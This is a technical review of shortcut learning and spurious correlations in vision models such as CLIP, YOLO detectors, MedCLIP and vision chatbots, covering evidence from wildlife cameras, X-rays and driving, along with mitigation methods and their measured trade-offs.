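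The wording of the class texts explains a little more. When Sarridis and colleagues used 80 different phrasings, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars worst-group accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak but would be statistically significant for 194 independent models. On CounterAnimal, larger models kept their advantage with 80 phrasings, with a drop of 15.9 points for a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B and 10.8 for the ViT-H/14.

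The choice of photographs matters more. An ImageNet-trained model chose the groups for CounterAnimal-I. On that set, the drops for the LAION-2B models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, were 16.5, 15.8, 12.7, 16.3 and 12.4 points. The largest model still had a smaller drop than the smallest, but the trend was much less regular.

The two studies' results on data size differ less than their conclusions suggest. Training a ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, a fivefold increase in data, reduced its drop on CounterAnimal from 20.9 to 20.0 points and raised its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 66.4% to 67.2%. Some of the 0.41 correlation with data size comes from models that learned very little. Those trained on only 13 million pairs averaged 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet and 21.2% on UrbanCars' worst group.

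Smaller patches helped across the studies. Increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average. With the same training data, it also made the accuracy drop on CounterAnimal 4 to 9 points larger.

Chatbots that accept images still use shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of these chatbots on 124 spurious correlations and found that even the best models of the time often relied on the correlations.

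### The 25-point gain from curated data

Both studies found that models did better when trained on carefully filtered data. Sarridis and colleagues report that, on UrbanCars, models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they treat as unfiltered. They attribute the difference to curation alone.

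But the networks differ too. The averages for DFNDR-2B are almost the same as those for the MobileCLIP2 family on all three tests, so the two groups probably consist of nearly the same models. MobileCLIP2 models are compact, whereas the CommonCrawl average includes some of the largest networks in the study:

| Network trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 69.2% |
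| ViT-B/16 | 70.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | 48.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | 26.8% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 55.6% |

The two smallest networks average 70.0%, which would reduce the gap to about 9 points. Even that gap may not come from filtering alone, because DFNDR-2B was also put through a step called dataset reinforcement. DFN-2B, which was filtered with the same approach but not reinforced, averages 62.8%.

The same network can score lower when trained on curated data. A ViT-B/16 scored 70.8% when trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B and 61.2% when trained on DataComp-1B, a smaller but filtered set. A ViT-B/32 scored 1.2 points higher with DataComp-1B than with CommonCrawl-2.5B.

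CounterAnimal provides better evidence that curation helps because it allows comparisons between models with the same network and about the same amount of training data. For a ViT-B/16, accuracy dropped by 20.0 points with LAION-2B and 14.4 with DFN-2B. For a ViT-L/14, it dropped by 16.0 and 10.2 points. DFN-2B's advantage was smaller when an ImageNet-trained model chose the groups, at 1.9 points for the ViT-B/16 and 4.5 for the ViT-L/14.

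The type of filter also matters. Keeping the image-text pairs that CLIP scores as good matches seems to make models more likely to rely on words written in an image, as the SCAM results suggested.

### Effective robustness

A more accurate model can show a smaller drop in accuracy because it makes fewer errors overall, even if it depends on the background just as much. Among the LAION-2B models, ViT-B/16's error rate rose from 26.8% on CounterAnimal's easy photographs to 46.8% on the hard ones, while ViT-bigG/14's rose from 12.4% to 23.0%. The larger model's increase was about half as large in percentage points, but its error rate grew by a factor of 1.85, compared with 1.75 for ViT-B/16.

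*Effective robustness* takes overall accuracy into account. Researchers plot many models' accuracy on ordinary images against their accuracy on difficult ones, and fit a trend $\beta$. A model's effective robustness is how far it lies above that trend:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=A_{\text{hard}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{easy}}(f)\big)$$

If models that score 85% on the easy photographs typically score 70% on the hard ones, a model that scores 85% on the easy ones and 73% on the hard ones has an effective robustness of 3 points.

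Wang and colleagues found that larger models and better data still helped on this measure, but more data helped much less. Three CLIP models got between 85.0% and 85.7% of the easy photographs right. On the hard photographs, a ViT-B/16 trained on DFN-2B scored 70.6%, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 70.3% and the LAION-2B ViT-H/14 scored 73.1%. These models have different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, but the differences between them are small compared with the drops of 13 to 15 points from easy to hard photographs.

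### When does CLIP generalise to new styles?

Much of CLIP's reputation for robustness comes from its performance on images in unusual styles, such as sketches. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested whether CLIP can recognise objects in a style absent from its training data. They trained their own CLIP models on datasets of similar size, changing only the mix of styles and classes. The table shows accuracy on sketches of a fixed set of test classes. Every model's training data included photographs of those classes.

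| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, and sketches of other classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs, other styles, and sketches of other classes | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on clip art, paintings and other styles helped CLIP recognise sketches, even when the training data contained no sketches. Surprisingly, training on sketches of some classes didn't help it recognise sketches of other classes.

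Kempf and colleagues suspected that CLIP had learned a shortcut, namely that a sketch always shows one of the classes it had seen as sketches during training. Those classes were also possible answers in the test. When they replaced these training sketches with sketches of classes that weren't possible answers, accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. The new sketches came from a different dataset, which may explain some of the gain, but the result fits the suspected shortcut well. Adding data that covers only some of the classes can therefore create a spurious correlation.

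The same problem may have contributed to CLIP's failure on doodles. A model trained on doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes, but only 1.7% of doodles of the other classes. It processed doodles largely separately from other images, so it couldn't apply what it had learned from photographs.

Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. More varied styles helped the classifiers too, but CLIP was consistently better on unfamiliar styles than classifiers with similar accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers suggest that CLIP's richer captions explain the difference. Learning from captions may therefore help with new styles even if it doesn't protect against a background that predicts the label.

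## When does a reliance cause failures in use?

A reliance causes harm when the model uses the attribute, the attribute's link to the target changes, and the resulting errors matter. The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from wildlife cameras, where systems that work well at familiar sites often fail at new ones. The evidence on cars, X-rays and household robots comes mainly from stored images and simulations.

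Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians at crosswalks and 70% of those elsewhere. If a share $q$ of all pedestrians are at crosswalks, the share it finds overall is

$$R(q)=0.9q+0.7(1-q)$$

The detector finds 86% of pedestrians in a city where four in five are at crosswalks, but only 74% in a city where one in five is. The miss rate almost doubles, from 14% to 26%, although the model has not changed. A company that tested only in the first city, and looked only at the average detection rate, would have had no warning of this increase.

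Whether the extra misses matter depends on the use. Someone who counts pedestrians over a month can correct for a known miss rate, but that correction doesn't help an emergency braking system. As with SAIA's crosswalk result, the two rates alone don't prove that the detector relies on crosswalks.

### Wildlife cameras in new places

A wildlife camera stays in one place and photographs the same trees thousands of times. If badgers visit only one camera in a dataset, a model can learn to recognise badgers by that camera's trees. A random split puts photographs from every camera into both the training and test sets, so the trees still help the model in the test. As *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) notes, the 2018 study by Beery, Van Horn and Perona showed that such tests substantially overstate accuracy at new locations.

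*Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviewed 201 studies of AI for wildlife cameras. Of these, 62% tested a system on data from outside its training conditions, such as new sites or a later period. Another 30% used only a random split. The share with a harder test hasn't risen since 2020.

The table shows some of the results. The rows use different measures, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable.

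| System | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Global classifier adapted to 15 Australian species, new camera areas | F1 0.964 | F1 0.909 |
| Six networks, new locations | 95.6% accuracy | 68.7% accuracy |
| YOLOv5 system moved from forest to heathland | 96% accuracy | 47% accuracy |
| Vision-language model moved from African to American images | 84.8% | 16.2% |

(F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.)

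The YOLOv5 system did no better than random guessing on the heathland, although the cameras had the same design as before. It didn't identify any birds correctly. MegaDetector, a detector trained on images from many projects, had 99% precision and 98% recall at the same sites. MegaDetector had an easier task because it only has to find animals, not name them, but its results show that the animals were visible.

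A new location also changes the light, the camera angle and the mix of species, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model had learned the background. Cropping provides better evidence. In one study in Alsini's review, a classifier given whole photographs scored an F1 of 0.47 in familiar conditions and 0.27 in a type of habitat it hadn't seen. With photographs cropped to the animal, the scores were 0.77 and 0.73, so the loss shrank from 0.20 to 0.04. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which probably explains much of the improvement in familiar conditions, but enlargement alone less easily explains why most of the loss from a change of habitat disappeared.

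Backgrounds can also change even when a camera stays in place. At watering sites in Texas, a model from 2017 wrongly reported an animal in 4% of that year's empty daytime images and 22% of those taken at the same sites in 2019. Alsini attributes this type of decline to changing vegetation.

Some systems do work well at new sites. *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment* describes a puma classifier that was trained on photographs from New Mexico and performed well in California, where the scenery and cameras were different. The classifier received images cropped to the animal, and its training images came from 11 brands of camera. Alsini similarly found that the systems that transferred well had been trained on data from many places.

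Errors in labelling photographs matter most when they distort what biologists want to measure, such as *occupancy*, the share of sites where a species lives. Occupancy estimates can tolerate false-positive rates of up to about 20%. In a study of three desert species, fully automatic labelling was right for 82% to 96% of images, but its false-positive rates ranged from 10% to 88%. Despite this accuracy, the occupancy estimates were between 33% too low and 166% too high. The review doesn't say how many of the false positives were caused by image backgrounds.

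Developers still release new detectors without testing them at new sites. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) presents a YOLO26 model for British wildlife, trained and tested on 48,165 labelled objects. Its average precision was 98.4% at an IoU of 0.5, but the test images came from the same pool of sites and cameras as the training images. Fergus and colleagues say they left testing at new sites to future work. A random split may also put near-identical photographs from one visit in both sets. In Alsini's review, one detector scored 96% on leaked test data and 26% in the field. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) recommends testing models at unseen sites before relying on them in operation.

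Most of these results still don't document failures in use. Researchers worked only with archived images in 57% of the studies and reported a field trial or a working system in 35%. The archived photographs are real, but a drop in accuracy on them shows what would have gone wrong rather than what a conservation project actually lost.

### Driving

The evidence on driving is less direct because it comes from stored photographs, edited images and simulators. In these tests, pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults, and YOLO26M missed more objects in unusual scenes. None of the tests involved accidents, so we can't tell from them whether a shortcut has caused one, or how often that happens.

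A test on single images can overstate or understate the danger. A car's camera takes many images per second, so a detector gets several chances to find each pedestrian. If it missed 30% of pedestrians in each image, and the misses were independent, it would miss the same person in five consecutive images only 0.2% of the time. But misses caused by the background aren't independent, because the same street stays behind the pedestrian. In the worst case, the detector would miss the same 30% of people in all five images. Measuring how long misses last in real video would show which case is closer.

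To show that a shortcut caused an accident involving a pedestrian, investigators would need the recorded images and the detector's output. They would then have to change the suspected cue in the images without altering the pedestrian, and check whether the detector finds the pedestrian. They would also have to rule out the car's other sensors and its planning software as the cause.

### Chest X-rays

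Hospitals often put marks on their X-rays, which can help a model predict a diagnosis because hospitals treat different patients. A model that recognises an emergency hospital's mark can predict more pneumonia without using the lungs in the image, and its predictions fail at a hospital with other marks. The pneumonia classifier mentioned at the start dates from 2018. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) also lists a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues found that COVID-19 classifiers had learned traces of how hospitals took their X-rays. More recently, researchers found that PubMedCLIP gives X-rays similar embeddings when they carry similar text.

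Chest drains are a more dangerous cue. A drain treats a collapsed lung, so a model that looks for drains finds patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and may miss those who still need a diagnosis. In an older study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a healthy one.)

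Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, looked for such cues in MedCLIP, a CLIP-type model for medical images:

1. They froze MedCLIP's image encoder, a ResNet-50, so that it couldn't learn anything new.
2. They attached 17 linear probes, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end.
3. They trained the probes to detect a disease. They did this three times, for collapsed lungs in a US dataset and for collapsed lungs and enlarged hearts in PadChest, a dataset from a Spanish hospital.
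4. They compared the results for images with and without drains, and for two makes of scanner. At each layer, they also measured confidence, meaning how far the predicted probability was from 0.5.

The table shows the AUC of the final probe.

| Disease and dataset | All images | First subgroup | Second subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, US | 0.839 | Drain: 0.840 | No drain: 0.812 |
| Enlarged heart, PadChest | 0.905 | Imaging Dynamics scanner: 0.917 | Philips scanner: 0.893 |
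| Collapsed lung, PadChest | 0.875 | Imaging Dynamics scanner: 0.852 | Philips scanner: 0.801 |

The drain gap is 0.028, much smaller than in the older study. The probes were also overconfident, so their probabilities would mislead a doctor even where the AUC is high.

In the US dataset, confidence stayed low and similar for all groups through the first 13 blocks. It then rose, mostly for patients with a collapsed lung, and was higher for healthy patients with a drain than for those without. For the scanners, confidence jumped as early as the third block. Pedersen and colleagues consider these results consistent with earlier experiments on artificial cues, in which small objects affected the later layers and image noise affected the earlier ones. But images from one scanner also carry an "R" marker, and that group contains only four collapsed lungs, so the researchers don't claim to know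 which cue the probe used.

The last row of the table gives a stronger hint, because the AUC for all images is higher than for either scanner alone. The two scanners took about the same number of test images, but 78 of the 82 collapsed lungs were on Philips images. For the overall AUC to reach 0.875, Philips images with a collapsed lung must have scored higher than healthy images from the other scanner at least 94% of the time. They scored higher than healthy Philips images 80% of the time. The probe therefore separates the two scanners' images to some extent. This could be because of image noise or because the hospital used one scanner for sicker patients.

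None of this proves that MedCLIP relies on drains or scanners. Pedersen and colleagues didn't alter any X-rays, and the probes learned from data in which drains and collapsed lungs go together, so the reliance could come from the probes rather than MedCLIP. The drain labels are also unreliable. A program labelled the healthy patients' images, and it had missed a drain in three of the five that the researchers inspected.

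### Does learning from reports help?

An earlier experiment suggests that learning from text can weaken a medical shortcut. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) chose a symbol for each of five chest conditions and stamped the symbols onto 90% of their training X-rays. On nine out of ten of the stamped X-rays, the symbols matched the patient's conditions. On the other stamped X-rays, they showed exactly the conditions the patient didn't have. One network learned from the condition labels and another, a CLIP-type model, learned from radiologists' reports. Palepu and Beam then trained both further on about 2,200 X-rays without symbols.

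The table shows the average AUC on three versions of the same test images. An AUC below 0.5 means the model tends to rank healthy patients as sicker than sick ones.

| Model | No symbols | Symbol on sick patients | Symbol on healthy patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Learned from reports | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Learned from labels, then clean images | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
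| Learned from reports, then clean images | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The last column shows a large advantage for the model that had learned from reports, but only about a quarter of that advantage existed before the training on clean images. Before that training, the model's predictions also followed the symbol much more than the disease.

The comparison after clean training isn't quite fair either. The CLIP-type model got a new output layer that had never been trained on the symbols, while the other network kept its old one, which had learned to use them. Giving both networks a new layer would show how much of the advantage comes from the reports.

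The reports never mentioned the symbols, which probably helped. Radiologists do mention drains, so training on their reports encourages a model to represent drains. The experiment is therefore more consistent with the previous section's mixed results on CLIP's training loss than the paper's title suggests.

### A household robot

*Not What You Asked For* (2026) tested whether misleading text could make a simulated household robot fetch the wrong object. The robot had to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. Its original software doesn't use CLIP and ignores written words, so Iranmanesh and Liu added a CLIP model to identify objects.

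The test used only the 59 tasks, out of 1,199, in which the robot had succeeded without misleading text or had failed only when putting the object down. With misleading text in the room, it picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 (67.8%). The robot stores what it recognises in a map of the home, so it can act on a mistake later, even when the text is out of sight.

These failures came from deliberate tampering in a simulation, so they don't show how often ordinary labels would confuse a robot. In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot picked up the misleading label itself, and in the other three it took a knife that was in front of the label. The simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough without modelling the grip, so a real robot might have failed to lift a label from a table. Text was also far from the robot's biggest problem, since even without tampering it failed to find the right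 object in 72% of the 1,199 tasks.

### How a flaw spreads from a shared encoder

Many systems use an image encoder that someone else trained. In a chatbot such as LLaVA, CLIP's encoder turns the picture into embeddings, a small network translates them for the language model, and the language model writes the answer. If the encoder $f$ gives two different images $x$ and $x'$ the same embeddings, whatever the developers build on top, $g$, must treat them alike:

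$$f(x)=f(x')\;\Rightarrow\; g(f(x))=g(f(x'))$$

Training the language model cannot recover a detail that the encoder has discarded. Checking one chatbot against another with the same encoder doesn't help either, because both may make the same mistake.

The encoder usually keeps the detail but gives it too little weight, and later parts of the model can then compensate. As described earlier, LLaVA models named objects next to misleading notes more accurately than their own encoder did. But replacing CLIP with a similar encoder may not be enough. Iranmanesh and Liu point out that newer robot models such as OpenVLA use SigLIP, which misleading text also affects.

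Qu and Xie found signs that the chatbot LLaVA inherits CLIP's weakness on unusual word combinations. They trained a version of LLaVA with a CLIP encoder from LAION-400M and scored questions by how often their words appear together in that dataset's captions. In each of two test sets, accuracy was 15 points lower on the 5% of questions with the most unusual combinations than on the 5% with the most common ones. With OpenAI's encoder, the gaps were 10 and 13 points. Using the largest of four encoders instead of the smallest reduced the gaps by less than 2 points.

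The language model could cause part of these gaps, because it was trained on text in which the same words appear together. Questions about unusual combinations may also be harder for other reasons.

Hosseini and colleagues, who developed SpurLens, tested an encoder without its language model. They trained simple classifiers on its embeddings and found an average gap of about 6 points between images with and without a strong cue, close to the gap for the chatbot Qwen2-VL. This suggests that the problem starts in the encoder. But the gap depended on the classifiers' training images, so the classifiers may have learned some of the reliance from those images. The language model probably contributes too, since Qwen2-VL sometimes reported an object in a black image, which contains no visual cues.

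They also tested Qwen3.5, a chatbot from February 2026. The table compares it with Qwen2-VL from 2024. Each cell gives the results with and without the strongest cue.

| Test | Qwen2-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects recognised, COCO | 95.3% / 80.1% | 96.9% / 86.4% |
| Objects recognised, ImageNet | 98.4% / 91.7% | 97.0% / 83.3% |
| Objects wrongly reported, COCO | 13.5% / 1.8% | 6.8% / 0.3% |
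| Objects wrongly reported, ImageNet | 12.1% / 0.5% | 18.8% / 1.9% |

The newer model did better on COCO and worse on ImageNet, so there is no clear trend. SpurLens picks the largest of many gaps, and ranking COCO photographs at random gave the older chatbots recognition gaps about as large as Qwen3.5's 10.5 points. The false reports on ImageNet are harder to attribute to chance, because they were about ten times as common with the cue as without it.

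### SpuriVerse

SpuriVerse is a broader test of chatbots, with 124 spurious patterns. One example is a person who carries ski poles while walking and whom a chatbot describes as skiing. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, researchers built the test in four steps:

1. They collected 11,225 multiple-choice questions about images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly.
2. GPT-4o selected 1,717 errors that a spurious cue might explain, and people accepted 194 of them.
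3. For each one, an image generator drew ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it.
4. They kept the question if at least one of three chatbots was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue.

Of 15 chatbots tested, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best scored 37.9% on the 124 original questions, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. The same chatbots answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly.

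The below-chance scores result partly from how the questions were selected. GPT-4o had answered every one of them wrong, and other chatbots are likely to give the same wrong answers. The gap between these scores and the scores on ordinary questions also doesn't measure the effect of the cue alone, because the two sets contain different questions.

The generated pictures avoid some of this problem. The best chatbot, o4-mini, correctly answered 51.5% of the questions about generated pictures with the cue. But some patterns could have passed the last step by chance. Suppose a cue has no effect and three chatbots each answer half of the questions correctly, independently of each other. With ten pictures per group, at least one chatbot would show a drop of 30 percentage points or more about 35% of the time.

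SpuriVerse tests only complete chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the errors come from the image encoder, the language model or the training that joins them. A better test would be to train several chatbots with the same language model and different encoders, then compare their answers about the same picture with and without the ski poles.

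## What reduces a reliance, and at what cost?

Several methods make CLIP much more accurate on images that break a known correlation, but they often lower average accuracy by a few points. They help less when nobody has identified the shortcut, and can even make CLIP rely on it more. There is less evidence for YOLO, and retraining it on altered scenes brought only small gains.

| Where the remedy acts | What it does | What someone must know beforehand |
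|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds, removes or edits images so that the attribute predicts the label less well | Which attribute to vary |
| Training loss | Gives more weight to groups on which the model does badly | The group of every training image, or a way to guess it |
| Last layer | Retrains only the final classifier on balanced images | The groups in a smaller, separate set |
| Text prompts and embeddings | Rewords the class texts or removes the attribute from the embeddings | Usually the attribute's name or labelled examples |

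Changes to the data can be broad, like the web filtering described earlier, or aimed at a particular group. *SAGE* (2026) takes the second approach, using generated images to fill in underrepresented combinations.

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is an older baseline that changes the training loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to large neural networks. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, while group DRO minimises the average loss of the worst group:

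$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. Suppose one group contains 95% of the images and has an average loss of 0.1, while a second group contains the other 5% and has an average loss of 0.9. Changing the weights so that these losses become 0.2 and 0.4 would lower the worst group's loss, which group DRO minimizes, but raise the overall average, which ordinary training minimizes, from 0.14 to 0.21.

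Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises the rare images. Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and once the network fits every training image perfectly, no group has any loss left to reduce. On CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ordinary training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, worst-group accuracy was 88.3% with group DRO and 25.0% with ordinary training, but average accuracy was 2.8 points lower with group DRO.

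### Retraining the last layer

The other older baseline, deep feature reweighting (DFR), needs group labels only for a separate set of images. DFR trains a network normally, freezes everything except the final layer, and trains a new final layer on a set with the same number of images from each group. This works if the network has learned both the bird's shape and the water but gives the water too much weight in its final decision.

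Retraining the last layer sometimes helps even when nobody has balanced the groups. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that this was mainly because the groups were better balanced in the separate set used for retraining than in the training data. When both had the same balance, retraining brought no improvement over ordinary training.

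### How the baselines compare on CLIP

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, compared both baselines with newer methods on CLIP. Their own method, PPA, doesn't need group labels for the training images:

1. Remove from each image embedding the directions of the class texts, such as "a photo of a waterbird". Train a classifier on what remains, which pushes it to use the background.
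2. Treat the images this classifier gets wrong as the ones that break the correlation.
3. Train a second classifier to predict both the class and whether the first classifier was wrong, with a correction for the size of each group. Combine its outputs into one score per class.

The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. All the trained methods kept CLIP's encoder frozen.

| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
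|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 54.2% / 92.4% | 26.5% / 88.2% | 55.0% / 88.0% | 27.0% / 85.9% |
| Ordinary classifier | 7.9% / 93.5% | 65.9% / 97.6% | 11.9% / 94.7% | 28.3% / 94.7% |
| Group DRO | 75.1% / 83.8% | 90.8% / 96.4% | 84.1% / 89.5% | 88.3% / 91.2% |
| DFR | 73.2% / 83.8% | 89.7% / 97.8% | 80.0% / 92.8% | 85.6% / 90.8% |
| Projection of class texts | 74.0% / 78.7% | 68.8% / 84.5% | 82.2% / 84.4% | 76.1% / 86.2% |
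| PPA | 84.3% / 88.3% | 87.2% / 94.6% | 91.1% / 92.1% | 90.4% / 91.0% |

PPA had the best worst-group accuracy in three of the four columns, but the older baselines did slightly better with the larger model on Waterbirds and are still worth using when group labels are available. The zero-shot results are a less reliable reference point. Rubinstein and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 83.6% for a ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, so the apparent gain over zero-shot CLIP depends heavily on the set-up, probably including the class texts.

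PPA isn't entirely free of group labels either. Zhu and colleagues chose the final version of each model by its worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires group labels for those images.

### Projecting an attribute out of the embeddings

Projection removes an attribute from CLIP's embeddings without retraining CLIP. It first needs a direction $u$, of length 1, that represents the attribute. One can take the difference between the embeddings of "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", or train a linear classifier on labelled images and use the direction it finds. The corrected embedding is

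$$x'=x-(x\cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose an image embedding has a component of 0.2 along the gender direction and the embedding of the text "nurse" has a component of 0.1. Projection removes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 from their similarity, before any rescaling, which can be enough to change the answer from "nurse" to "doctor".

Another approach replaces individual entries of the embedding with neutral values. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can't work well, because information about gender, race and age is spread over many entries. In a test on FairFace embeddings from a CLIP ViT-B/32, a linear classifier predicted gender with 94.7% accuracy from the original embeddings and 94.0% after the method replaced 100 of the 512 entries.

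Their own method finds the direction that best predicts the attribute, projects it out, then repeats both steps on the result. The removed directions together form a *subspace*. The method then adds back the same neutral average for every image. Accuracy at predicting gender fell to 92.9% with one direction removed, 67.7% with five and 59.3% with ten, compared with 50% for chance.

Removing more directions also damages other information. Removing ten age directions, for example, lowered accuracy at predicting gender from 94.7% to 55.5%.

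Removing the subspace had a small practical advantage over the simpler method of replacing entries. On FACET's 52 occupations, removing five directions lowered the disparity between groups from 11.60 to 9.94 and accuracy from 52.17% to 51.29%. Replacing entries lowered disparity to 10.15 and accuracy to 52.14%. The 0.21 difference in disparity is well within the reported uncertainty of about 0.8 for each method. The paper's formula for disparity can't produce values above about 3.8 points with 52 classes, so the figures probably measure differences in accuracy within each occupation. The evidence that the attribute occupies a subspace is therefore much stronger than the evidence that removing the subspace makes CLIP fairer than replacing entries does.

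Other methods correct the scores without changing the embeddings. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a text for each combination of class and attribute, such as a waterbird on land, and a small set of example images for each. If a new image lies far from a combination's examples, the method lowers the image's score for that combination. This avoids training, but someone must still name the attribute and supply images with class labels.

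### Fine-tuning with sparse autoencoder features

Fine-tuning CLIP on a new task can make it worse on images unlike those in the task. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, tried to prevent this with a method called SAE-FT. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model and then fine-tuned CLIP with the loss

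$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\lVert\Delta r-W\Delta s\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}|s_k|$$

$\Delta r$ is the change in an image's representation, $\Delta s$ is the change in its $p$ feature activations, and $W$ contains the features' directions. The second term penalises changes that the autoencoder's features can't express. The third penalises activating features that were inactive for that image in the original model ($s_k^0=0$), but CLIP can still give more or less weight to the features it already used.

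The table shows results for a ViT-B/16. The simple penalty limits the size of $\Delta r$ without using an autoencoder.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Simple penalty | SAE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 81.3% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Four shifted versions of ImageNet, average accuracy | 59.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| Wildlife cameras, new conditions, F1 | 35.6 | 34.7 | 38.1 |
| Satellite images, new conditions, worst-group accuracy | 40.2% | 42.8% | 42.8% |

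Most of the benefit on ImageNet comes from keeping the representations close to the originals, which the simple penalty does almost as well as SAE-FT. Morelli and colleagues call the gains over that penalty marginal. The wildlife result is more promising, though SAE-FT's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs.

SAE-FT can be used without identifying a shortcut first, but it doesn't target any particular shortcut. It protects against some new reliances but doesn't remove old ones. For example, if the original CLIP already has a grass feature active in an image of a cow, SAE-FT can increase that feature's weight without a penalty from the third term.

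### Mask pooling for detectors

Pooling, a standard step in many networks, combines neighbouring values into one and can mix an object's features with those of the background. In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) tried to keep the two sets of features separate with an object mask. For each 3-by-3 patch, their method averages only the object pixels if they make up at least half the patch, and only the background pixels otherwise.

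They trained detectors on Cityscapes street scenes, then pasted the objects from the validation images onto random backgrounds. The table gives average precision, out of 100, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Original scenes | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.4 | 43.1 |
| ResNet-50 with mask pooling | 73.6 | 59.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 39.9 | 9.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with mask pooling | 54.7 | 43.8 |

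For the ResNet-50, mask pooling reduced the drop caused by random backgrounds from 22.3 to 13.8 points. But the detector received correct masks even during testing, which show where the objects are. That probably explains part of the improvement, especially since the detector also did better on the original scenes. Giving an ordinary detector the masks as an extra input would show how much of the gain comes from this information.

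The masks must also be accurate. Enlarging them by a factor of 1.1 lowered the ResNet-50's result on the original scenes from 73.6 to 65.6, which is about what it scored without mask pooling. Mask pooling also worsened detection of bicycles and motorcycles in the tests with altered backgrounds, perhaps because the detector had lost useful context. Son and colleagues didn't test a YOLO model.

Masks also can't separate a cue from the object if the cue is inside the object. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) draws this distinction between the background in Waterbirds, which a mask can separate, and gender in CelebA.

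### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Most of these tests involve only one known shortcut. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and colleagues introduced UrbanCars in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* to test two at once. They trained ResNet-50 models on images in which the background and a second object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, when one or both cues were misleading.

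| Training method | Attributes labelled | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None in training | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |

Group DRO with only background labels reduced the reliance on the background but more than doubled the drop in performance caused by a misleading object. The reverse happened with only object labels. DFR showed the same pattern more weakly. The models still did somewhat better than the ordinary model when both cues were misleading, but testing only the labelled shortcut would have missed the larger drop from the other one.

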